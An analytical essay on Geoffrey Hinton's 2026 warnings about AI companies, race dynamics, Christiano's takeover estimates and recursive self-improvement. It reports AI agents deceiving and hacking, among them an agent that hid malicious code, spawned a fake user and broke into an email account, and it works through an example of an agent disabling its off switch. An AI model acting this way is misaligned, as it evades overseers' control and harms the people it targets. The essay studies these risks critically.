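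Capture can also happen during testing. Huo reported doubts about how independent outside evaluators are, and an evaluator who depends on a company for access has a reason not to annoy it. Fees from drug companies also pay for much of the FDA's work on new medicines, but a drug company cannot choose its reviewer or move its application to a more lenient one. An AI regulator could similarly charge every large developer a fee and assign the evaluators itself.

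## Whether AI company leaders put money before safety

Hinton wants independent testing partly because he does not trust the people who run AI companies. In The Guardian he named Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI. He said they understood the risks and did not care. "They'd rather have the money. That's my belief," he added, as quoted in International Business Times' *A Pioneer In AI is Wondering Whether Humanity Might Be Better Off* (2026).

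He offered this as an opinion and cited no document or private conversation to support it. His November claim is about character, but in March he had made a milder criticism about incentives. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported him saying that companies were focused on short-term profits and gave little thought to where AI would lead in the end.

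Hinton was blunter still in an interview with the London newspaper City AM. "I wouldn't buy a used car from any of them," he said, according to Koopman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' takes aim at Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg*. He criticized Altman most harshly. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Hinton praised the moral compass of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had helped remove Altman, but said Sutskever was not so good at political manipulation. He called Altman "the exact opposite". Hinton said he would have fired Altman too, though he joked that he would have waited until after a funding round. He is not a neutral judge of the dispute, because Sutskever is his former student.

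Altman had said in September that the world should believe OpenAI would do the right thing, because the company knew how much was at stake, according to 新浪网's *“AI教父”最新警告* (2026), which includes a Chinese translation of the Guardian interview. Hinton told The Guardian that he did not trust Altman at all.

The claim that all three men understand the risks is well supported only for Altman and Musk. Altman signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Musk signed an open letter that year asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Zuckerberg signed neither. For about a decade his senior AI scientist was Yann LeCun, who dismisses the threat to humanity, so Zuckerberg may sincerely think the danger is small, which could be a disastrous mistake but would not be greed.

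Money is also an odd motive for men this rich. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, though he has invested in companies that do business with it. A desire to gain power or to be first might explain their behaviour better.

### How leaders who care could still race

Competition is a more charitable explanation for much of what Hinton dislikes. 新浪网 points out that a company that wants more time for testing may fear that a rival will take the market first.

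Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down for safety or race. The table shows one company leader's score for each outcome, counting money, safety and anything else that leader wants. The rival's scores work the same way.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

If its rival slows down, a company scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If its rival races, it scores 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is better either way, so both companies race and score 2 each, although each would score 3 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

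Suppose a government imposes a penalty worth 2 on any company that races. If the rival slows down, racing now scores 2 and slowing down still scores 3. If the rival races, racing scores 0 and slowing down still scores 1. Both companies therefore slow down, and both are better off than they were without the penalty. A leader in this position should welcome a rule that binds every company, including their own, but a leader who cares only about money and expects to make more of it in a race has no reason to want one.

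Companies release models repeatedly, so they might also be able to cooperate without a government. Each could slow down for as long as the other does, and race from then on if the other ever cheats. A company that cheats gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so cheating leaves it worse off on average if there is always a better than even chance of another round. But each company has to be able to see what the other is doing. The arrangement also fails if leaders think the next model could decide the race for good. Recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to think this, so companies may find it hardest to cooperate when AI is most dangerous.

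Hinton's remedy is the same whether or not company leaders care about safety, since neither kind of leader will slow down alone. But leaders who care will probably keep voluntary promises if they can check that their rivals do too, while those who don't will break them when nobody is checking.

In *The Big Whine*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) rejects the race as an excuse. He argues that leaders who really thought their product could cause a catastrophe would shut the company down, as a fertiliser maker should if its product caused cancer. But if rivals were selling the same fertiliser, closing one factory would save far fewer people. Baker's argument is stronger against a company that adds to the danger by being ahead, because if it stopped, the world's most dangerous model would arrive later.

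Some critics suspect that AI company leaders warn about AI to make money, either by advertising how powerful it is or through regulatory capture. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that many of these leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which 72% wanted more priority for safety research. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it does not answer Hinton's accusation that the leaders understand the danger and go ahead anyway, since leaders who have warned about AI for years have understood the danger all along.

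### What each company has supported

How companies respond to rules that apply to everyone is a fairly good test of the two explanations. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue those that did not, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025, the EU asked developers to sign its voluntary code of practice. The table compares how the companies responded to both and to the September 2026 call for a slowdown.

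| | OpenAI | xAI | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bill, 2024 | Opposed it | Musk supported it | Opposed it | Thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| EU code, 2025 | Signed | Signed only the chapter on safety | Refused | Signed |
| Slowdown call, 2026 | Altman agreed | Musk agreed | Zuckerberg pushed back | Amodei made the call |

The results do not fit Hinton's grouping of the three men. Musk supported a binding law that would have covered his own company, which is what a leader caught in a race should do. Meta's record fits the accusation best, although a company that thought the risks were exaggerated would have made the same choices. The race alone does not easily explain OpenAI's opposition in 2024. The company said it preferred a federal law, but there was no prospect of one soon.

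The September call began on the morning of Saturday 12 September with Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei warned that rogue agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. That is sooner than Hinton's deadline. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed early that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening.

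Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that a researcher had resigned from Anthropic days earlier and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Members of Congress were also demanding action before the November elections. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said the call for a slowdown would otherwise look like a bid for regulatory capture.

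Sacks had commercial and political objections to the plan, but his test is fair. A leader who puts money before safety might still endorse a slowdown, because an endorsement costs nothing, while delaying a product or a stock market listing can cost billions.

### OpenAI

By August, OpenAI had paused some model work and held back Astra, Axios reported. In September, Altman said the company would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

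These delays were costly, which is some evidence that Altman cares about safety. But they came after an embarrassing failure, when regulators and customers were watching closely, and even an indifferent leader might have decided that another incident would hurt the company more than a delay. The delay to Astra was also fairly short. People outside the company were using GPT-6 Astra by the autumn, according to AFP's "'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers" (October 2026).

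Altman's own statements weaken the argument that competition forces AI companies to take risks. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports him saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or for an exemption from antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Huamani quotes him saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". If he is right, competition does not excuse OpenAI for resuming its hacking tests in July after missing several warning signs.

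OpenAI also failed to keep a 2023 promise to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the following year that the team never got close to that amount and that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The other leader, Sutskever, left the same week.

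David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left after the summer's incidents and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' "OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns..." (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

People who resign in protest usually give up a good salary, so they probably mean what they say. They also know how the company makes decisions. But they cannot see its leaders' motives much better than outsiders can. A safety team's shortage of computing power, for example, could result from a chief executive who is indifferent to safety or one who is desperate to keep up with Google. And employees who think the company is careful enough have little reason to say so publicly.

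The lawsuits against OpenAI may eventually provide better evidence. In October eight state attorneys general accused the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press' "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" (October 2026). OpenAI says it has "industry-leading" protections for different ages. If the allegations are true, competition is a poor excuse, because a company can protect teenagers without falling behind in frontier research. International Business Times reports that OpenAI also faces a suit over the Hugging Face intrusion, and that OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government website in June but nobody discovered it until August.

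None of these claims is proven, but a court can force a company to hand over internal messages. Such documents showed that American tobacco executives had privately known much more about the dangers of smoking than they admitted. Internal messages from AI companies could confirm or refute Hinton's belief about their executives, which public statements cannot do.

### Musk and Zuckerberg

Musk's record is contradictory. In March 2023 he both signed the letter asking for a pause and registered a new AI company. *Amodei, Altman, Musk* (On Law and Us, 2026), an unsigned blog post, quotes him as saying about a month before the September call that "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it". He reasoned that the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. If the quotation is accurate, he had weighed the danger and decided to accept it on everyone else's behalf, which is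 reckless but different from preferring money.

In October, Musk proposed that rival companies review one another's models before release, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* (2026). This resembles the inspections that American nuclear operators set up after Three Mile Island. Rivals have the skill to find problems, but they would also learn one another's secrets and could profit from delaying a competitor. A company that is behind has an additional reason to support the idea. In November, Musk admitted that his latest model was not as good as Anthropic's and predicted that his next one would overtake Anthropic's within two or three months, which suggests that he was not planning to slow down.

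xAI's conduct is worse than its leader's warnings would suggest. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that competitors normally publish, and added one about six weeks later. In January 2026, regulators in several countries took action after Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children. Publishing test results and blocking such images would have cost little in a race, so these failures are better evidence of indifference than the speed at which xAI builds models.

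Zuckerberg is in an unusually strong position to slow down. The chief executive Stuart Russell described said that leaders who tried would "just get replaced", but Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders cannot remove him. He could still lose customers and researchers to competitors. Huamani reports that in September he pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. A month later, Meta introduced its most capable models yet.

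Meta's published 2025 safety framework allows for stopping work on a model if the risk is critical and the company cannot reduce it, but Meta itself decides whether those conditions are met. In 2025 Reuters found that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. As with Grok's images, competition over frontier models does not explain why anyone approved such a rule.

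Hinton therefore has good reason to say that outsiders should not rely on these men's good intentions. His stronger claim, that none of them cares, goes beyond the public evidence. Musk's support for regulation and Altman's delays count most against it. The claim may also be wrong about Zuckerberg if he does not believe in the danger at all.

### Anthropic and the race with China

Hinton did not include Amodei in his accusation. He told Channel 4 News that Anthropic worries more about safety than the other companies, but he asked whether it would be better to work there in the hope that it wins or to "just try and slow everything down anyway", Kennedy reports.

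The case for Anthropic starts from the assumption that somebody will build very powerful AI soon. If the most careful company stops, the others carry on and a less careful one leads. In the race example, a careful company that slows down alone gets the worst result, and a reckless company wins. A company at the frontier can also study the most capable models, show that safety measures are practical and speak to governments with authority.

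China makes this argument stronger because no American law can slow down a Chinese company. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian governments, above all China's, and that projects connected to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them if they slow down more. Someone who fears what such a government would do with superintelligence could reasonably think losing the lead is as dangerous as moving too fast.

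If accepted, however, this argument supports a limited slowdown. If China is six months behind, American companies could use up to six months for safety work without falling behind China, provided they slowed down together. Amodei accepts this. He also wants agreements with China, beginning with a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Later steps would be testing models before release and, hardest of all, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

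Hinton has good reasons to remain doubtful. A Chinese developer can make the same argument about the United States, and each side's preparations then justify the other's. Nobody can measure the lead exactly, so a company can always say that it is too small to allow a slowdown. It is also unclear whether China would race regardless. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart, but by November the Communist Party's theory journal was warning that AI might escape human control.

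Claude broke into real organisations despite Anthropic's reputation for caution. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's "AISN #81" (September 2026). In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause training if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping alone would not help if competitors kept going. This is the race explanation from inside a company, and it shows how competition can lead people to abandon a promise they probably meant.

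### The listing and the delay

Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, the largest on record, according to the Associated Press' "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (November 2026). Kennedy writes that the company has yet to make a net profit and has committed to spending $1 trillion on infrastructure. Spending that much requires rapidly growing sales, and the quickest way to get them is to release better models.

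The founders tried to protect the company from this pressure, and each has promised to give away 80% of their shares. A trust whose members cannot directly own Anthropic shares elects most of the board, and the founders control just over half of the votes on nearly everything else, according to Fortune's "Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk..." (October 2026). Outside investors therefore cannot order Anthropic to go faster, but they can sell, and a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and to keep staff who own shares. The arrangement also leaves the public relying on the judgement of seven founders, much as Meta's shareholders rely on Zuckerberg's.

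On 30 November, Amodei announced in his second essay on pacing that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Alignment means making a model pursue what its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI, and it has paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve.

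Anthropic's training delay is better evidence of concern than OpenAI's, because Anthropic acted without a fresh scandal and without waiting for its rivals. But the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days (December 2026, "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'"). Smaller experiments continue during the delay, so the company does not lose six weeks of progress. For the same reason, the delay uses up hardly any of the lead over China, and the argument about China would allow a much longer delay.

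Investors do not seem to have minded. Fortune reported that on 4 December the shares were about 45% above their original price. A few days of trading prove little, but they don't support the idea that investors punish any company that slows down.

### Whether worried staff should leave

Yoshua Bengio has gone further than Hinton's question to Channel 4. On 8 October 2026 he published a post titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". Companies need skilled researchers even more than they need computers, so a large departure could slow them down without any law. People who leave can also speak more freely, and the companies can no longer point to them as proof of good intentions.

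But one researcher who leaves is in much the same position as a company that slows down alone. The employer hires a replacement, who may be less worried, and the work continues. Safety staff can also do things that outsiders currently cannot. Anthropic's employees, for example, found Claude's break-ins by searching the company's records. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, has stayed even though he puts the risk of human extinction within ten years above 10%, according to "AISN #81".

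Staff can also put pressure on their employers without resigning. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow down automated AI development. Amodei, Altman and Musk said something similar more than six weeks later. An employee deciding whether to stay could consider what they would have the power to stop. A safety researcher who can end a dangerous test is probably more useful inside the company, while one who can only write a report afterwards has a much weaker reason to stay.

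## Superintelligence in three years and the risk to human survival

In Dublin on 13 November, Hinton said EU leaders should prepare for superintelligence, a larger warning than his forecast of a Chernobyl-scale AI incident. According to some headlines, he predicted that superintelligence would kill people within three years, but the three-year figure came from another researcher, who was talking about the risk that people lose control of AI.

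### What the leaders discussed in Dublin

AI was on the agenda mainly because Europe is behind in it. António Costa wrote on X that the meeting would focus on the EU's competitiveness, its "AI sovereignty" and its role in international cooperation on AI governance, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). AI sovereignty means being able to build and run AI without depending on foreign companies. Stanciuc reported that the EU's plan for seven gigafactories had stalled because member states disagreed about competitiveness spending in the 2028–2034 budget. A year of incidents with rogue agents had also made safety more urgent.

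Of the two outside speakers, Arthur Mensch of Mistral was to discuss Europe's place in the global AI industry, and Hinton was to cover safety, cybersecurity, jobs and the wider effects on society, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026).

EU leaders meet behind closed doors, so there is little public record of what Hinton told them. *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Hinton planned to warn them about superintelligence and thought the public had not yet understood how deadly it could be. His remark that humanity could be "toast" if it cannot control AI fits that plan.

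According to *Yapay Zeka Kontrolü Üç Yılda Kaybedilebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), the session with Mensch stressed that Europe should develop its own models and depend less on outsiders. Mistral makes such models, so it would benefit. The policy would also make the slowdown Hinton wants harder to arrange, because more companies and governments would have to agree to it. But European governments could inspect a European developer more easily than an American one.

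The leaders concluded that Europe needed more investment and closer cooperation. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen expected to raise about €30 billion for the gigafactories and estimated that Europe's broader technological independence would take at least €500 billion. Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation on AI, and promised to make AI's effect on society a central theme of the EU's 2027 Social Summit. Kalaycı reports that the leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 in Alden Biesen, Belgium.

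The investment plans included sums of money, while the plan for safety was another meeting 12 weeks later. This was not a refusal to act, since the EU already has its AI Act and leaders do not normally take formal decisions at informal meetings. But it suggests that Hinton can get leaders' attention without changing their priorities.

### Whose three years, and whose 18 months

The three-year figure comes from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, a US research organisation. He previously led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined the board of its foundation. From 9 to 11 November he gave the Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series that Hinton hosts, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*.

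Christiano began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and a person trying to stop them would have as little effect as one trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards.

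Christiano was describing a three-year period in which people might lose control, and he did not say that everyone would be dead at the end of it. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. The headline on Sanganee's article, in which Hinton warns that AI will kill us in three years, gets the speaker, the event and the certainty wrong, although the article attributes the warning to Christiano.

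The 18-month figure comes from Hinton's account of the lectures. He told The Telegraph that he had been saying AI might become smarter than people within ten years, but that Christiano said it might happen within 18 months, which Hinton found frightening. The figure probably refers to AI overtaking human intelligence. Christiano mentioned three years and six to 12 months in his opening remarks, so the 18 months may come from a later evening, or Hinton may have misremembered.

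Before the lectures, however, Hinton had himself given short deadlines for preparing. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that he told reporters in September that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. In October he told The Guardian that people had only "a couple of years to adapt", Constantin reported. Neither deadline is a date for the end of humanity.

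In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast episode published on 16 November, Christiano told the host, Patel (2026), that the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at roughly one in three if development did not slow.

| Period | Who gave it | What it refers to |
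|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | Hinton | An AI "Chernobyl" |
| 1 year | Christiano | About a 10% chance of an AI takeover |
| 1 year | Christiano | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, without a slowdown |
| 18 months | Hinton, describing Christiano's lectures | AI may become smarter than people |
| 3 years | Christiano | A "high risk" of a takeover, about 50% at full speed |
| 10 years | Hinton, before the lectures | AI may become smarter than people |

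Christiano's 50% estimate for three years assumes that AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). Without such steps, he thinks the one-year risk is also higher than 10%. A 10% risk every year would add up to only 27% over three years, and it would take about 21% a year to reach 50%.

His career makes his warning worth taking seriously. He helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots and led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He spoke on the podcast as a private citizen, not for OpenAI. But his percentages are judgements, not calculations from past cases, and they are far higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.47% for a catastrophe by the end of 2030. That catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, which a takeover might not do, but this difference alone can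 hardly explain such a large gap.

### How AI could speed up its own development

Forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon, such as Christiano's, depend heavily on recursive self-improvement, which Hinton told Channel 4 News is close. AI researchers think of a change to a model, write the code, run an experiment and keep the change if it helps. AI agents can already do parts of this work. If they come to do nearly all of it, each new model could help build the next one sooner. Christiano expects AI itself to accelerate progress, according to *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026).

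Such feedback does not have to produce an explosion. Suppose AI's capability takes 12 months to double, and the improved AI then does research twice as fast. The easiest ideas are gone, so the next doubling takes more research. If it takes 1.4 times as much, the AI finishes in 1.4 / 2, or 70%, of the time, which is 8.4 months. If every later doubling also takes 70% as long as the one before, the total time in months is

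12 + 8.4 + 5.88 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40

The total never passes 40 months, however many doublings there are. But if each doubling needs 2.2 times as much research as the last, each takes 10% longer than the one before, and progress slows even though AI is doing the research. The table shows the month in which each doubling would be complete.

| Doubling | Each takes 70% as long | Each takes equally long | Each takes 110% as long |
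|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 20 | 24 | 25 |
| 3rd | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| 5th | 33 | 60 | 73 |
| 10th | 39 | 120 | 191 |

After three years, capability would have doubled six times in the first case, three times in the second and twice in the third, making it 64, eight or four times its starting level. The three cases look much alike for the first year or two, so people might not know which one they were in until late.

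No real system can double forever, so something would have to interrupt the first case before month 40. The most likely obstacle is that some research cannot be sped up. Suppose researchers spend half of the first 12 months thinking and programming, which faster AI shortens, and the other half waiting for experiments to run on a fixed number of chips. Even if ideas never get harder to find, the second doubling takes 3 + 6 = 9 months, the third takes 7.5, and none takes less than six, so progress is still very fast but does not accelerate without limit.

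The calculation also treats capability as a single quantity, though it has no agreed unit. A model can become twice as good at programming without becoming twice as good at choosing which experiments are worth running.

### What AI was contributing to research in 2026

AI was already writing most of the code at the leading companies in 2026 and doing a growing share of their research. According to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026), Christiano told Patel that hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month had helped change his mind. Christiano also cited METR's finding that AI progress had doubled, and Patel asked him why, in that case, the companies' revenue growth was slowing. Feedback could explain faster progress, but so could more chips and more human researchers.

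Mathematics may be unusually easy to speed up because a computer can check a proof, whereas testing a new way of training a model may take weeks on thousands of chips.

In "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year, doubling in efficiency roughly every four and a half months. To show that AI was speeding up its own development, researchers would need to find that the doubling time was getting shorter and that AI was the reason. Employees' impressions are a poor substitute for that evidence. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much time the tools save.

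Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive still vary widely. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports that Hinton told his Toronto audience it was closer than he had ever believed. But Hinton's 2025 range for AI with humanlike abilities extended to 20 years, and even Christiano's one-in-three chance within a year makes a longer wait more likely. Someone who expects a long wait can still think an early arrival is likely enough to prepare for.

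Christiano wants to interrupt the feedback before it gets stronger. He thinks developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, because if a company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and get ahead. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got far enough into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to take most of their work on algorithms. He thinks fixing this would take months, possibly six to 12. He admitted few people agree with him about stopping.

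### Why such a system might remove people

Hinton's argument that AI smarter than people would be dangerous also requires that the system adopt subgoals, that people get in the way of them, and that the system have the means to remove people. Greater intelligence alone would not make it dangerous.

A subgoal is an aim that a system adopts because it helps achieve the goal it was given. For example, a person who wants to catch a flight adopts the subgoal of getting to the airport. Staying switched on, getting more computing power and keeping others from interfering are subgoals that help with almost any goal.

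Suppose an AI agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that people will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Disabling the off switch would raise that to 90%. An agent that compares plans only by their chance of success would therefore disable the switch if it could, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

In an interview with The Atlantic, reported by Ma, Hinton gave the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. Greater intelligence would therefore prevent this mistake, but only if the system also cared what people meant. Hinton said of present models, "Their main concern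 is to achieve whatever goal you give them."

He thinks that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control, "because that's the way to get stuff done". A parent in a hurry ties a small child's shoes for the same reason. In this scenario, people lose the power to decide even though nobody wishes them harm.

The incidents of 2026 support the first two steps on a small scale. In his lecture, Christiano described a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The software's maintainers stood in its way. According to Field, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user to make the request look reasonable, and hacked a maintainer's email. It treated people as an obstacle without being told to. But it lied and hacked to finish a set task, which is far from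 trying to take over a country.

The evidence that AI protects itself is weaker. Hinton mentioned cases in which a model tried to blackmail a person who threatened its task. In the best-known case, which Anthropic published in 2025, the company and the engineer were fictional, and the researchers had deliberately left the model few other options. The attack on Hugging Face died down as the agents' runs ended, and nobody has reported that the agents tried to keep themselves running.

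The third step is the least developed. "It could easily get rid of us," Hinton told Kennedy. Kennedy quotes him saying that there would be many ways, but does not describe any. A superintelligence might find ways people cannot foresee, as a strong chess program finds moves its opponent did not consider, but this also makes the claim hard to test. The hacking skills of present agents are evidence that AI could seize computers, but not that it could defeat armies or survive without the people who run power stations and make chips.

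### "Alien beings" and a "significant chance"

Hinton used the phrase "alien beings" in The Guardian in October and again with Channel 4 News. He means that people are creating minds that may be more capable than their own and that did not evolve as humans did. If people learned that such beings would arrive from space in a few years, they would prepare urgently, and Hinton wants them to treat AI the same way. In 2023, he said it was as if aliens had landed and nobody had noticed because they spoke such good English.

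The comparison is misleading in one respect, because AI models learn from human writing. Hinton said that they understand language "much the same way we do" in an interview that TMTPost published as *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He fears that they might want strange things. Field reports that he said in Toronto that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things.

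Hinton did not put a number on the "significant chance" that AI exterminates humanity. In October he had told the BBC's Newsnight that a 10% risk of extinction within ten years was not an unreasonable estimate, according to *Čuveni nobelovac* (Benčić, 2026). He did not go as far as endorsing that figure, but his comment suggests that "significant" need not mean "more likely than not".

### Objections and replies

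Yann LeCun has long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. In a 2019 Scientific American essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that people associate the two because humans evolved as social animals, among whom dominance helped individuals survive and have children. AI has no such history. This counters the idea that an intelligent machine will naturally want to rule, but Hinton's argument does not depend on that idea. The agent in the example disables its switch because doing so improves its chance of finishing a task.

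LeCun's objection is stronger for AI with modest goals. A system that translates letters would gain little from another data centre, and it finishes before anyone would want to stop it. The danger rises when people tell agents to pursue a broad aim for months, such as making a company as profitable as possible. Companies could reduce the risk by giving agents narrow tasks and limiting how long they run, though customers will often pay more for agents that need less supervision.

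Contrary to another objection, engineers cannot easily design the danger away, as the switch shows. An engineer might give the agent some credit for being switched off, so that it has no reason to resist. If finishing the task is worth 1 and being stopped is worth 0.5, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.82, while disabling it is still worth 0.9. If being stopped is worth 1, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.92, but the agent can now do even better by provoking people into stopping it. Only a value of exactly 0.9 makes the agent indifferent, and in reality nobody knows the probabilities that precisely.

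Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a current training method that Christiano helped invent, has a related weakness. People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kinds they like. Hinton pointed out in Toronto that producing answers people like differs from pursuing the goals they intended. He compared a person supervising a superintelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. Once people cannot tell good work from bad, they will give high ratings to work that looks good even when it isn't.

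The problem may still have a solution. Anthropic's newer models attacked real targets less often than Mythos 5 did in the simulated test, which suggests that training can help. Christiano expects better grading and fewer opportunities for reward hacking to keep working for the next few generations of models. But Patel writes that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion.

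Several approaches together could be more promising than any one alone. If three methods each had a 40% chance of working and succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%. But methods that all depend on people judging a model's behaviour could easily fail together. Developers would also have to know which method had worked before relying on it.

Physical limits are the third common objection. Chips take months to make, factories take years to build, and an AI system cannot learn everything about biology or engineering by thinking. This is a good argument against a takeover in the next few months, but it is less reassuring over 10 or 20 years, because slower progress delays superintelligence without making it safe. Christiano also argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have little chance of controlling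 it. It might not need its own factories if it could persuade, pay or deceive people who had them. But killing everyone would also destroy the system as long as it depended on human workers.

### Hinton's hope for an AI that cares

Hinton does not think people can keep a superintelligence under control by force. He told TMTPost in 2025 that the safest course was to build AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby. He knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, which was a baby controlling its mother. The baby can do this because evolution gave mothers strong reasons to care, including hormones that reward nurturing and an inability to ignore a baby's crying.

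A superintelligent AI might be able to rewrite its own code and remove any maternal instinct its makers had built in. Hinton replies that it would not want to, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instinct, even if life would be easier without it, because they know their child would suffer. If a "rogue AI mother" appeared, he thinks other AI mothers would have to restrain it, since people could not.

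The reasoning is sound, but it applies equally to bad goals. An AI with a harmful goal would also avoid changes that might remove it. Developers would therefore have to get the caring right before the system became too powerful to correct. Hinton does not explain how to do this. Maternal care took millions of years to evolve, and it still fails in some human mothers.

His plan is meant to help humans survive superintelligence, but it would also give up human self-government. "We are the babies, and the AI is the mother," he said, and he expected company leaders to dislike the idea. By Christiano's definition, AI has already taken over if AI systems pursue goals, make the decisions and cannot be stopped, even if they are kind.

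### Why this is not the Chernobyl forecast

People can recover from a Chernobyl-scale incident, but perhaps not from an AI takeover. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," Hinton told The Guardian in October.

Either prediction could be right and the other wrong. Criminals might black out a country next year using an AI model no more capable than those of 2026, while superintelligence never arrives or turns out to be obedient. Or power grids and payment systems might hold through 2027, and people might lose control of a much more powerful system in 2035. An uneventful 2027 would refute the Chernobyl forecast but provide very little evidence about superintelligence.

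A blackout would not prove Hinton right about superintelligence. If criminals directed the attack, it would mostly show that they had a powerful tool and that the power company had poor defences. The blackout would be much stronger evidence for his larger fear if a rogue agent caused it while people were trying to stop it.

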